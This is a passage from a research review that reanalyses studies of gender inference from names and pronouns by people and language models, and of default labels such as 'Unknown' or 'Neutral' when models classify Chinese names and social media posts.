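A smaller study did give its classifiers a third option, and compared them with people. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) inferred the perceived gender of users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They used genderComputer, which uses name statistics by country, and paid workers to check the tool on 440 usernames. The tool labeled 80% of these usernames male, 10% female and 10% unknown.

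Five workers saw each name, chose "Male", "Female" or "Neither", and rated their confidence. Each vote counted for two, one or zero points depending on that rating. A name whose top two scores were tied or one point apart was labeled "Neither".

In 17 cases where the tool could not assign a gender, the workers labelled 14 names male and 3 female. The researchers see this as people assuming a man by default, but the evidence is thin. The tool can fail on a name because its statistics don't cover it, even though the name may be obviously male to a person. Also, eight in nine of the names that the tool did label were male. At that rate, about 15 of the 17 would be men's names, slightly more than the 14 that the workers labelled male.

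The paper appears to swap precision and recall in the same check. The tool had labelled 44 names female, and the workers disagreed with 18 of those labels. The tool's female *precision* was therefore 26 of 44, or 59%, but the paper lists this figure as recall. The researchers then decided that the tool had been right about nine of the 18, which raises the figure to 35 of 44, or 80%, and the paper lists this one as precision. So the reported rise in female recall from 59% to 83% seems to compare a precision with a recall. If the initial precision and recall are swapped, recall rose only from 79% to 83%.

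Amendola and colleagues also ran two language models on the names. For female names, Mistral-7B had a recall of 33% and an F1 of 49%, which imply a precision of about 95% (88% to 100%, allowing for rounding). So it rarely labelled a name female, but was nearly always right when it did.

The researchers report that Mistral-7B often labelled women's names "Neither", so its default may well have been that label, as Llama 2's was in the 2024 test. In a two-label test, low female recall with high female precision would suggest a male default. With three labels, we would also need to know how many women's names the model labelled male, which the researchers don't report. The results also don't show how it would have labelled the "Neither" names if it had been forced to choose male or female.

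Llama-3-8B did better, with 88% accuracy and F1 scores of 94% for men and 78% for women. The list has so few women that the same number of errors lowers the female F1 score far more than the male one, so this gap could appear without a bias against women's names. F1 also doesn't show whether the model more often labeled women as men or men as women.

### How people fill in a missing gender

Better evidence of a male default in people comes from psychology. Gardner and Brown-Schmidt (2024), in *Biased inferences about gender from names*, gave American participants short texts about a character with no stated gender. They had asked 50 other people to rate 90 first names from masculine to feminine, then picked 21 that covered the whole range, including several androgynous ones.

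In the first experiment, 457 people completed fragments such as "Jordan woke up early to walk the dog. After making coffee". Each person saw only first names, only last names or only full names. The researchers recorded which pronoun people used, never asked about gender, and excluded anyone who guessed the study was about gender bias. In the second experiment, 1,351 people read seven short stories, did some arithmetic, and then typed each character's gender from memory. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

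| How the text named the character | "She" | "He" | Other | Recalled as female | Recalled as male | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 43.7% | 49.2% | 7.0% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 1.1% |
| Full name | 48.3% | 47.6% | 4.1% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 2.7% |
| Last name | 7.9% | 82.0% | 10.2% | 12.9% | 79.7% | 7.4% |

When given only a last name, people wrote "he" about ten times as often as "she". Some may have meant "he" generically, so the second experiment asked participants directly for the person's gender. The male default shrank slightly but was still very large.

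A surname like "Smith" is weak evidence for a man, because English speakers refer to men by surname more often than they do women, especially at work.

The totals for first names look balanced because the list of names was balanced. The lean toward "he" shows up in the middle of the range. "She" overtook "he" only when a name was somewhat feminine, past the midpoint between masculine and feminine. Jackie, an androgynous name that leans feminine, still drew "he". Chris, which leans masculine, drew answers without a pronoun more often than it drew "she".

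The evidence for this smaller effect is less secure. The main analysis of the first experiment counted pronoun-free answers together with "he". When Gardner and Brown-Schmidt left those answers out, the overall tilt away from "she" for first and full names was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the second experiment, the tilt remained significant after the same change. They also cite older studies in which about 75% of readers labelled a character with a gender-neutral name male. That is a one-gender share of at least 75% in this report's terms, so a language model that labels three in four neutral names male would roughly match those readers.

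### Choosing "he" or "she" for a mechanic

Pronoun tests check language models for a similar default without using names. *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 sentence templates, each with two people and one missing pronoun. In "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair," the missing pronoun refers to the mechanic, whose gender isn't given.

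The models had to pick the masculine or the feminine pronoun. The researchers left out "they" because it fits a person of any gender and so carries less information than "he" or "she". That makes the comparison cleaner, but the test can't show whether a model would have avoided a gendered pronoun if allowed to.

They ran each template many times at a temperature of 0.5 and collected at least 200 valid answers per setting. Half the prompts listed the masculine pronoun first and half the feminine. They used the share of "she" answers to each template to estimate the model's probability of choosing "she".

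| Model | Parameters | Lean with no other context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22 billion | Centred on 50%, little lean |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | Masculine |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | Masculine |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Slightly feminine |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Masculine |

A model that answers "she" half the time overall might choose at random for each sentence, or it might always say "she" for nurses and "he" for mechanics. Kumar and colleagues plot the share of templates that always drew the same pronoun, which helps distinguish these cases, but they don't state the numbers. They do say that GPT-OSS-20B's probabilities cluster around 50%, so it is closer to choosing at random.

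Some of GPT-OSS-20B's apparent balance could come from a preference for a position in the list of options. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% once the two orders were pooled, and would look perfectly fair. When the sentence stood alone, option order generally predicted the models' answers better than stereotypes did.

Stereotypes still had some influence. The researchers had ratings of how feminine people consider the role for 279 of the templates, and these ratings correlated with the choice of "she" in every model except Gemma. A masculine lean across the whole set therefore partly reflects the roles in it, and a different list of jobs could shift that lean.

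### One more sentence changes the answer

The researchers then put a sentence about the same two people before the template, with a pronoun for the *other* person. In the mechanic example, they add that the customer's car will be ready in the morning, using either "her car" or "his car". This reveals the customer's gender but not the mechanic's.

The added sentence still changed the answers. When it contained "her", all five models became more likely to choose "she" for the other person. When it contained "his", most became slightly less likely to choose "she", and GPT-OSS-20B became much less likely to. Irrelevant sentences with no pronoun ("The sky is blue", "North is south") had smaller effects on the distribution of answers. The correlation with stereotypes disappeared in every primed setting except Llama with a masculine pronoun, where it was weaker.

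The model with the weakest gender preference on isolated sentences was also the one most influenced by a single "his". Earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite found the opposite effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which tended to give the second person the other gender.

One explanation is that the models confused the two people. When the researchers asked the models which person the blank referred to, Phi-4 and Gemma were right 74% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B 62%, Llama 58% and Qwen 45%, where guessing would give 50%. If a model misreads the blank as referring to the customer, it makes sense for it to copy the customer's pronoun. That is still a fault, but it reflects poor reading comprehension more than a gender default.

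The study has no human baseline either. People might also be swayed by the added pronoun, or might avoid using "she" for two different people in a row.

The paper's most striking figure is that between 19% and 52% of cases show "irreducible" dependence on context. It comes from a method called Contextuality-by-Default. The 360 templates form 180 pairs, with one sentence about each person, and either sentence can come first. Score "she" as +1 and "he" as −1, and call the two pronouns X and Y. The measure is

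ΔC = |⟨XY⟩₁ − ⟨XY⟩₂| − (|⟨X⟩₁ − ⟨X⟩₂| + |⟨Y⟩₁ − ⟨Y⟩₂|)

where the angle brackets are averages and the subscripts give the order of the sentences. The first part is how much the pronouns' tendency to match changes with the order. The part in parentheses subtracts what could come from either pronoun just becoming more or less common, as when a model tends to repeat whatever it saw last. If something is left over, the researchers call the pair contextual.

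By this test, 52% of the pairs were contextual for Phi-4, 39% for Gemma, 27% for GPT-OSS-20B, 22% for Llama and 19% for Qwen. These are shares of sentence pairs, not shares of answers flipped by the added sentence. Option order mattered here too. For GPT-OSS-20B, more than a quarter of the pairs were contextual when the masculine pronoun was listed first, but only 3% were when the feminine one was first.

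The formula also has a problem. The methods section calculates ⟨XY⟩ as ⟨X⟩ times ⟨Y⟩, so ΔC can never be greater than zero, because when two numbers between −1 and 1 change, their product can't change by more than the two changes added together. Every model would then score 0%. The reported percentages must come from another calculation, which the released code may show. The shift towards "she" after "her" doesn't depend on the formula and is much better evidence that the default moves with context.

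### The direction does not carry over between tasks

Forced choice may itself affect which gender becomes the default. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) describes a test in which models write the opening of a story about a character in a given occupation, and the researchers then look for gender cues in the text. The prompt doesn't reveal that gender is the subject. The paper's title indicates a lean toward women, whereas Phi-4, Gemma and Qwen lean masculine on pronouns. The format might not be the cause, since the models and occupations could also differ.

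At least one model family leans toward one gender on names and the other on pronouns, although the direction of the lean on names is disputed. Herrero Solana and colleagues found the same lean on names in all 25 of their models, which include members of the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen families. Kumar and colleagues found that, on pronouns, Gemma, Phi and Qwen lean masculine and Llama leans slightly feminine. Gemma, Phi and Qwen therefore change direction between the two tasks if the shared lean on names is female, and Llama does if it is male. The two studies may have used different versions of these models.

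The evidence suggests that people default to male, very strongly for a bare surname and modestly for an androgynous first name. Language models follow no such general rule. To find out whether a classifier will label the Alexes on a list of authors as men or women, one has to count the labels it gives to neutral names, because a pronoun benchmark won't show this.

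## Models that answer "unknown": Chinese names in 2026

The forced-choice tests in the last section can't show what a model does when it can answer "Unknown". Pipal and colleagues gave three language models that option when asking about the gender of 10,000 Chinese given names. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of the names and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71.6%, so "Unknown" was the default label for both, much as "neutral" was for Llama 2 in the 2024 test. But in a smaller trial, rewording the question made Haiku assign a gender to every name.

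The names were in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, which records only how a name sounds. Characters with different meanings can share one spelling, even when some are typical of women's names and others of men's. *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research* (2024) illustrates this with the many characters spelled "yan". In Complexity Science Hub's *About Not My Gender*, an analysis of 2,603 characters used in given names, the syllable alone explains about 24% of the variation in how male or female the characters are.

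Conventional tools often fail on these names too. In *How accurate are gender detection tools*, Sebo (2022) found that NamSor gave the wrong gender or none for 53% of 20,000 pinyin names. According to *The Legibility Gap*, the dictionary program gender-guesser returns "unknown" for most Chinese names because they are not in its list. A language model has no such list, so researchers have to run experiments to learn what its "Unknown" means.

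### The names and the prompt

Pipal and colleagues selected names from a dataset that records the gender of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies. They kept the pinyin names with at least ten bearers and drew 2,500 from each of four groups, defined by the percentage of bearers who are women: more than 80%, 50% to 80%, 20% to 50%, and less than 20%. No name in the sample is evenly split, so 5,000 have a female majority and 5,000 have a male majority. By the 10% rule that You and colleagues used, at least half of the sample is neutral, a far larger share than in an ordinary list of Chinese people.

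A label counts as correct if it matches the majority gender of the name. "Unknown" never counts as correct.

The models were prompted to classify "the likely gender of academic authors based on their names" and give a "best estimate: Male, Female, or Unknown". The prompt included the country code for China but did not explain when to answer "Unknown". Some researchers include a fallback rule for this in their instructions. The models almost never refused the task, so nearly all the missing labels are "Unknown" answers.

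With the same instruction, Haiku answered "unknown" for only 4.3% of 300 mostly Western political science authors.

### High accuracy on few names

| Tool | Coverage | Conditional accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 6.2% |

The three language models have higher conditional accuracy than the lookup service Genderize.io but far lower total accuracy, which counts unlabelled names as misses.

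A tool can raise its conditional accuracy by withholding its least certain labels, even if the rest stay the same. Domínguez-Díaz, Goyanes and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names*, ran NamSor on 5,779 names, most of them European. It labelled them all and got 7.0% wrong. They then discarded every label to which NamSor gave a probability of 0.55 or less. This removed 315 labels, left the others unchanged, and cut the error rate among those remaining to 4.8%. By subtraction, 146 of the 315 discarded labels were wrong, so NamSor had done little better than chance on those names.

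We can test whether a language model is doing more than this by scoring both tools on the same names. On the 735 Chinese names that Haiku and Genderize.io both labelled, each got 85.4% right, so Haiku's lead of almost 15 points disappears. Gemini keeps part of its lead, with 87.7% right against 80.9% for Genderize.io on the 2,308 names they both labelled. Gemini also has some information about Chinese names that Genderize.io lacks, since it labelled about a quarter of the 2,069 names for which Genderize.io returned nothing and got 87.7% of those right.

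Another fair way to compare two systems is at matched coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does. This means adjusting one system's confidence cut-off until it answers as many questions as the other, then comparing their error rates. Pipal and colleagues did this with race labels for North Carolina voters. Haiku labelled about half of the voters and was right on 89.3% of those, while a conventional tool limited to its most confident half was right on 94.1%. They did not do the same for the Chinese names, although Genderize.io returns probabilities that would allow it.

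### Clear names and ambiguous names

The next table groups the names by the share of bearers who belong to the majority gender. Each cell gives coverage, then conditional accuracy.

| Majority share | Names | Haiku | Gemini | Genderize.io |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 1,496 | 4.8%, 56.9% | 19.2%, 69.0% | 83.4%, 58.1% |
| 60–80% | 3,504 | 5.0%, 66.1% | 20.4%, 74.5% | 81.4%, 62.2% |
| Over 80% | 5,000 | 11.5%, 94.4% | 36.8%, 95.7% | 76.6%, 80.5% |

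Both language models labelled the clearest names about twice as often as the most ambiguous ones, while Genderize.io labelled them slightly less often. Pipal and colleagues conclude that the models behave like classifiers with an internal confidence threshold, giving a gender only when their confidence is above it.

The threshold must be very high, though. Haiku answered "Unknown" for 88.5% of the names that are more than 80% one gender. If "Unknown" meant "unisex", Haiku would be wrong about thousands of names.

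Ambiguity also explains only part of why the labelled names were easy. About 70% of the names Haiku labelled come from the clearest group, compared with 48% for Genderize.io. Reweighting Genderize.io's results to match Haiku's mix of groups raises its accuracy from 70.4% to about 75%, well short of the 85.4% it reached on the names that both labelled. The names Haiku labelled must therefore be easier within each group as well. They may be the more common ones. When names are weighted by their number of bearers, Gemini's conditional accuracy rises from 87.7% to 97.6% and Haiku's from 85.1% to 91.6%.

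Matching the majority gender helps little for the most ambiguous names. Even a classifier that always matched it would correctly label only 55.5% of the people with names in the top row, and every tool scored between 50.9% and 52.0%.

### Most of the labels are "female"

Pipal and colleagues report recall and precision for the majority-female names. They calculate recall over all 5,000 of these names, including those the models labeled "Unknown". Readers can combine these figures with coverage and accuracy to estimate the results for the majority-male names, which the paper does not give.

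| Tool | Female recall | Female precision | Male recall (calculated) | Male precision (calculated) | Share of labels that are "female" (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 91.7% | 4% | 70% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 87.9% | 9% | 87% | 82% |
| Genderize.io | 61.6% | 69.2% | 50% | 72% | 56% |

Gemini's recall of 40.8% means it correctly labelled 2,040 names "female", and its precision of 87.9% means it gave that label to about 2,320 names in all. It labelled about 2,840 names, so it labelled the other 520 "male". It was right on about 2,490 names in total, so about 450 of the "male" labels were correct, or 9% of the 5,000 majority-male names.

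The language models had high precision but low recall for women's names, as they would if they labeled only the clearer cases. They answered "unknown" much more often for men's names. Gemini gave a gender to about 42% of the majority-female names and only 15% of the majority-male ones. Someone who ran Gemini on this list, dropped the unknowns and counted the rest would conclude that 82% of the names are women's, when only half are.

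The sample contains as many strongly male names as strongly female ones, so a difference in ambiguity is unlikely to explain this. Gemini's errors are skewed in the same direction. It labelled about 280 majority-male names "female" and about 70 majority-female names "male". The paper doesn't break down the labels by gender within each level of ambiguity, so the one-gender share for the neutral names alone is unknown.

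### Four ways of asking

The paper's most informative experiment is a small one in the appendix, where Pipal and colleagues tried four prompts on 200 Chinese names. One was the original prompt, one added five labeled example names, one added a message describing research on Chinese scholarly publishing, and the last asked which gender a pinyin name is more commonly associated with.

| Prompt | Haiku: coverage | Haiku: conditional accuracy | Gemini: coverage | Gemini: conditional accuracy |
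|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 94% | 26% | 94% |
| Five examples | 49% | 77% | 43% | 92% |
| Research context | 67% | 75% | 62% | 86% |
| More common gender | 100% | 55% | 81% | 81% |

Haiku labelled 16 of the 200 names with the original prompt and all 200 with the last one. The 91.8% in the main study is therefore a result for one model with one prompt, not the share of Chinese names that Haiku has no information about.

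The figure also depends on the researchers' choice of prompt. They used the original, which had the highest conditional accuracy but the lowest coverage and total accuracy. They noted that every prompt that raised coverage lowered conditional accuracy. With the original prompt, Haiku got roughly 15 of the 200 names right and Gemini 49, compared with 110 and 131 with the last prompt.

If wording only moves the threshold for giving a label, each looser prompt should add labels for names on which the model is less confident, without changing the labels it already gave. The added labels should be right less and less often, but still at least about half the time, which is the accuracy of guessing between two genders.

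Gemini fits this pattern well. With each successive prompt in the table, it labeled 34 to 38 more names, and about 88%, then 74%, then 63% of the added labels were correct. Under the original prompt, it had answered "unknown" for many names it could label correctly.

Haiku fits this pattern at first. The examples added 82 names, about 73% of them right, and the research context added another 36, about 70% right. But the last prompt added 66 names and only about 10 correct answers. If Haiku had kept its earlier labels and guessed on the 66 new names, it would have got about 133 names right, not 110. So the last prompt must also have changed some of Haiku's labels from the third prompt for the worse.

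An accuracy of 55% is about what a program would score by giving all 200 names the same gender, if the 200 are split like the main sample. Haiku may have switched its default from "Unknown" to a single gender, or it may have been guessing. The count of "male" and "female" answers would show which, but the paper reports only coverage and accuracy.

Some of these figures are rough because the sample had 200 names. Haiku's 94% is 15 names out of 16, and its conditional accuracy with the same prompt in the main study was 85.1%, so the fall to 55% is probably less steep than it looks. The rise in coverage from 8% to 100% is far too large to be chance.

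### How far a movable threshold explains the answers

Research outside name classification provides good evidence that models can apply such a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, and it got 63.7% right. They then added a fifth option for declining and a warning that it is "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline, and at about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline. When the researchers altered the internal activity associated with confidence in another model, Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions it declined varied between 66.5% and 7.0%.

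However, stating a confidence threshold in the prompt may not make a model follow it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions, telling them to abstain when their probability of being correct fell below a stated figure. Adding one line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated figure from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A name-classification prompt such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" therefore needs testing like any other.

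The permitted answers also affect how often a model leaves a name without a gender. Domínguez-Díaz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to answer with one of two letters. Across six wordings of the prompt, the models left at most 0.2% of names without a gender. Those names were easier than the Chinese ones, so the prompt may not fully explain the difference from Haiku's result.

Haiku 4.5's results on a different task point in the same direction. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* includes a bias test with questions about people from different social groups. When the text didn't contain the answer and the correct response was to say so, Haiku 4.5 was right 98.0% of the time, up from 88.8% for Haiku 3.5. When the text did contain the answer, it was right only 71.2% of the time, down from 76.7%. A stronger lean towards "unknown" would produce both changes, but Anthropic does not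 report how many of the new errors were "unknown" answers.

The wording test has a weakness as evidence for a threshold, because its last prompt changed the question from an author's gender to a name's typical use. If 57% of a name's bearers are women, "Unknown" is a sensible answer to the first question and "female" is the right answer to the second. Haiku could therefore have labelled more names without any change in its threshold. The paper also only summarizes the alternative prompts, leaving their full text to the replication code. If the last one no longer offered "Unknown", Haiku's 100% coverage is less surprising, though Gemini still left 19% of the names unlabelled.

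The study also cannot show whether either model recognizes a neutral name, because the original prompt had no "neutral" option and "Unknown" had to cover both unisex and unfamiliar names. Every name in the sample had a majority gender, so declining to choose was never the correct answer. A test that separates the two meanings would need both "neutral" and "unknown" options, and names split almost evenly between men and women.

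### What happens when researchers drop the unknowns

Leaving out unlabelled people can distort a result even if all the remaining labels are correct. Pipal and colleagues measured this with race instead of gender, using 19,998 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race and age are on record. The White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than the Black voters. Among the voters Haiku labelled, its labels gave a gap of 10.3 years, which is 6.0 years too large. When the researchers used the same voters' true race, the gap was still 4.4 years too large, so missing voters accounted for that part of the error and wrong labels for the other 1.6 years. Haiku had answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters. The Black voters it left unlabelled were 55.0 years old on average, against 50.1 for all Black voters in the sample. Filling in the missing labels with a conventional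 tool nearly eliminated the error in the age gap, but it increased the understatement of the gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters from 19 to 26 percentage points.

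## The same pattern in labelling social media posts

Language models also use default labels when they classify social media posts, and here too either label can be the default. One model may miss most of the offensive posts in a collection, while another may label most of the harmless ones offensive. Researchers often label posts to count how many fall into each category, and a model can get that count exactly right while mislabelling more than a quarter of the posts.

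### Four chatbots and a rule for unclear comments

Pramanik and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each label a quarter of their Bengali comments. All four also labelled a shared 20% of the collection, and human annotators labelled 500 comments for comparison. Under the guidelines, both the models and the human annotators were to use "Other" for an unclear topic, "Neutral" for an unclear sentiment, and "No" when unsure about hate speech or sarcasm.

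The table shows how many of the 500 comments received each label. The last column is the bias ratio, calculated from the average of the four chatbots.

| Label | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 | 1.23 |
| Neutral | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 | 1.23 |
| Hateful | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 | 0.30 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 | 0.39 |

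On average, the chatbots overused the fallback labels and underused the others. Pramanik and colleagues call this tendency universal among their models, but Claude used "Neutral" about half as often as the human annotators did, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok used it 1.4 to 1.5 times as often. Claude labelled 231 comments negative and the annotators labelled 90, so at least 141 of Claude's negative labels disagree with theirs.

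Claude's counts are puzzling, though. In the shared set, all four chatbots labelled as "Neutral" 70% of the comments that any of them called neutral. For the 500 comments, this share can be at most 37%, because Claude used the label 173 times and Grok used it 470 times. Either the 500 comments were unusual or Claude's labels for them came from a different run.

The text and the tables also disagree. The text gives bias ratios of 0.20 for hateful comments, 0.25 for sarcastic ones, 1.27 for "Neutral" and 1.29 for "Other". The first two would be right if Claude had labelled 7 comments hateful and 14 sarcastic, and the other chatbots' labels were unchanged, so the text may use an older set of Claude's labels.

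This affects the paper's headline finding, that the chatbots "failed to detect 79% and 75%" of hateful and sarcastic comments. The first figure is the difference between the 46 comments that people called hateful and the chatbots' average of 9.25, divided by 46. This is a shortfall in the count rather than a miss rate, because it ignores whether the chatbots and the people picked the same comments. With the counts in the table above, the shortfalls are 70% and 61%.

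The true miss rate can't be lower than the shortfall, since a chatbot that labels 10 comments "hateful" can find at most 10 hateful comments. But the miss rate can be much higher. Claude's shortfall for sarcasm is only 6%, but the 33 comments it labelled "sarcastic" could include anywhere from none to 33 of the 35 that people called sarcastic. Only a confusion matrix would show how many, and the paper doesn't give one.

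### Why agreement on "No" means little

Researchers often check labels by having several annotators label the same items and measuring how far they agree. Fleiss' kappa is a standard measure for more than two annotators. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two randomly chosen annotators agree on an item. Pₑ is how often they would agree if they assigned labels at random, using each label as often as the annotators did overall. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

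For sarcasm, the four chatbots had a kappa of −0.001, even though they all answered "No" for 96% of the shared comments. When any of them answered "Yes", it was nearly always one chatbot alone, and never all four. From these figures, two randomly chosen chatbots agreed on about 98% of the comments. But only about 1% of their labels were "Yes", and chatbots that answered "Yes" at random at that rate would also agree about 98% of the time.

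So the chatbots' near-perfect agreement is no evidence that they recognize sarcasm. Keeping only the labels on which two models agree could simply mean collecting their shared default. Agreement on the rare label is more informative. For hate speech, kappa was about 0.39, and when at least one of the four chatbots answered "Yes", on average 45% of them did. This agreement is weak but well above chance.

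Other models trained on such labels can learn the default too. Pramanik and colleagues trained further models on the chatbots' labels and tested how well three of them detected sarcasm in the human-labelled comments. All three had a macro-F1 of 0.48 and an accuracy of 93% or 94%. A program that always answered "No" would score 0.48 and 93%.

### Whether the fallback rule is to blame

Pramanik and colleagues call the pattern "instruction-induced label collapse" and conclude that their instructions caused it. But they report no run without the fallback rule, so the study can't show what the rule changed. The human annotators had the same rule and still found 46 hateful comments. That comparison is imperfect, because the chatbots were also instructed to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate", which isn't in the common guidelines.

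A proper test would run the same model on the same items with and without the rule. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, ran a similar comparison on logic questions whose correct answer was always "True" or "False". They tested three models, first with those two options and then with "Unknown" added. The models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions the models had answered "Unknown", the models got about 66% right.

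Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" changed the option's share of answers by at most 6.2 percentage points. The models seem to have used any spare option for doubtful cases without being instructed to. On questions with four lettered answers, however, adding "Unknown" had little effect. The results show that a fallback label can attract answers just by being on the list, but they come from logic and knowledge questions, so they don't show how much a fallback option matters for social media posts.

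Fallback rules are still in use. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (2026) describes a prompt that tells DeepSeek-V4-Flash to prefer "neutral" when it is uncertain.

### Missing offensive tweets and flagging harmless ones

Skewed labels also appear without a fallback rule. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open models with about seven billion parameters each (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on six tweet-labelling tasks: hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. The plain prompt asked for exactly one label from a list and gave no advice about unclear tweets.

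The table shows the errors on two of the tasks under that prompt. The share of harmful tweets missed is 100% minus the recall for the harmful label.

| Model | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets flagged | Hateful tweets missed | Non-hateful tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

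Zephyr rarely labelled a tweet offensive, while Mistral and Qwen labelled more than half of the non-hateful tweets hateful. Kotte calls the first pattern leniency and the second overcorrection. These terms describe a model's behaviour on a particular task. Mistral and Qwen's tendency to over-flag hate speech doesn't fully carry over to offensive language, where the share of offensive tweets they missed was larger than the share of non-offensive tweets they wrongly flagged.

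The published macro-F1 scores imply that about 28% of the tweets in the offensive-language test were offensive. Zephyr labelled about 10% of the tweets offensive, Mistral 31% and Qwen 34%. Two researchers who used different models on the same tweets could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of three.

Other work has also found errors in both directions. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, in which models trained only to follow instructions used the abusive label too rarely, and models also tuned on human feedback used it too often. Zephyr doesn't fit this division well, because it missed most of the offensive tweets even though Kotte describes it as heavily tuned on preferences between answers.

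Kotte also tried three other prompts. One presented the model as an assistant committed to safety, one described it as a deterministic labelling function, and one let it reason briefly before answering. None of them removed the errors for every model and task.

### How a correct total can hide wrong labels

Zephyr's hate-speech result looks perfect if one checks only the total. The test had 500 tweets, of which 215, or 43.0%, were hateful. Zephyr also labelled exactly 43.0% of them hateful. The error rates show what happened:

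| Model | Hateful tweets found | Hateful tweets missed | Non-hateful tweets flagged | Share labelled hateful | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 147 | 68 | 68 | 43.0% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Mistral | 204 | 11 | 172 | 75.2% | 94.9% | 54.3% |
| Qwen | 201 | 14 | 152 | 70.6% | 93.5% | 56.9% |

Zephyr missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 others, so its bias ratio is exactly 1 even though it mislabelled 136 of the 500 tweets.

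This cancellation depends on the mix of tweets. Let p be the true share of hateful tweets, m the share of them that the model misses, and f the share of other tweets that it flags. The share it labels hateful is

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The share of tweets labelled hateful, q, equals the true share, p, only when pm = (1 − p)f, meaning that there are as many misses as false alarms. With Zephyr's error rates, q = 0.239 + 0.445p, which equals p only when about 43% of the tweets are hateful. Zephyr would label about 28% of the tweets hateful if 10% were, and about 60% if 80% were.

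The errors also distort comparisons between groups. If the error rates stay the same, a 10-point rise in the true rate raises the rate in Zephyr's labels by only 4.5 points. Suppose 20% of the tweets in one community are hateful and 60% in another. Zephyr would label about 33% and 51% as hateful, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 18.

Checking only the total can lead someone to choose the worse prompt. When Zephyr reasoned before answering, it labelled 47.0% of the tweets hateful, four percentage points too many, but it missed only 20.2% of the hateful tweets. These two figures imply about 106 errors in all, compared with 136 under the plain prompt, even though the plain prompt's total was more accurate.

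Someone who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true share as p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f). *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about the Israel-Gaza war, corrects its totals this way, using the full confusion matrix. The correction assumes that the error rates from the checked sample also hold for the rest of the data, and it can't fix the labels on individual posts. The study took its reference labels from a single annotator, so its error rates measure disagreement with that person.

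### The middle label on abortion

Kotte's three models all used "against" too rarely when labelling 280 tweets about abortion as "against", "favor" or "none". In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets are against abortion. Under the plain prompt, Zephyr labelled 27.9% "against", and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%. Even the best combination of model and prompt reached only 53.9%. Zephyr gave the label only 78 times, so it can have found at most 41% of the 189 tweets that opposed abortion.

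Kotte reports that the models moved these tweets towards "none" and calls the pattern neutrality bias. The paper doesn't list how many tweets each model labelled "none" or "favor", so we don't know how many moved to each. The evidence covers only one topic, but it shows that a collection in which two thirds of the tweets oppose abortion can look evenly divided after a model has labelled it.

### Newer models and the neutral label

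Much newer models still have trouble with the middle label, but not on every dataset. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether a text supported, opposed or was neutral towards a given target. They used 3,006 pairs of English texts and targets, and 2,584 items from Chinese conversations. The table gives the F1 score for each label, in percent.

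| Model | Dataset | Against | Favor | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | English texts | 78.3 | 74.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | Chinese conversations | 79.5 | 82.7 | 58.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | English texts | 75.4 | 70.3 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chinese conversations | 75.8 | 77.5 | 64.0 |

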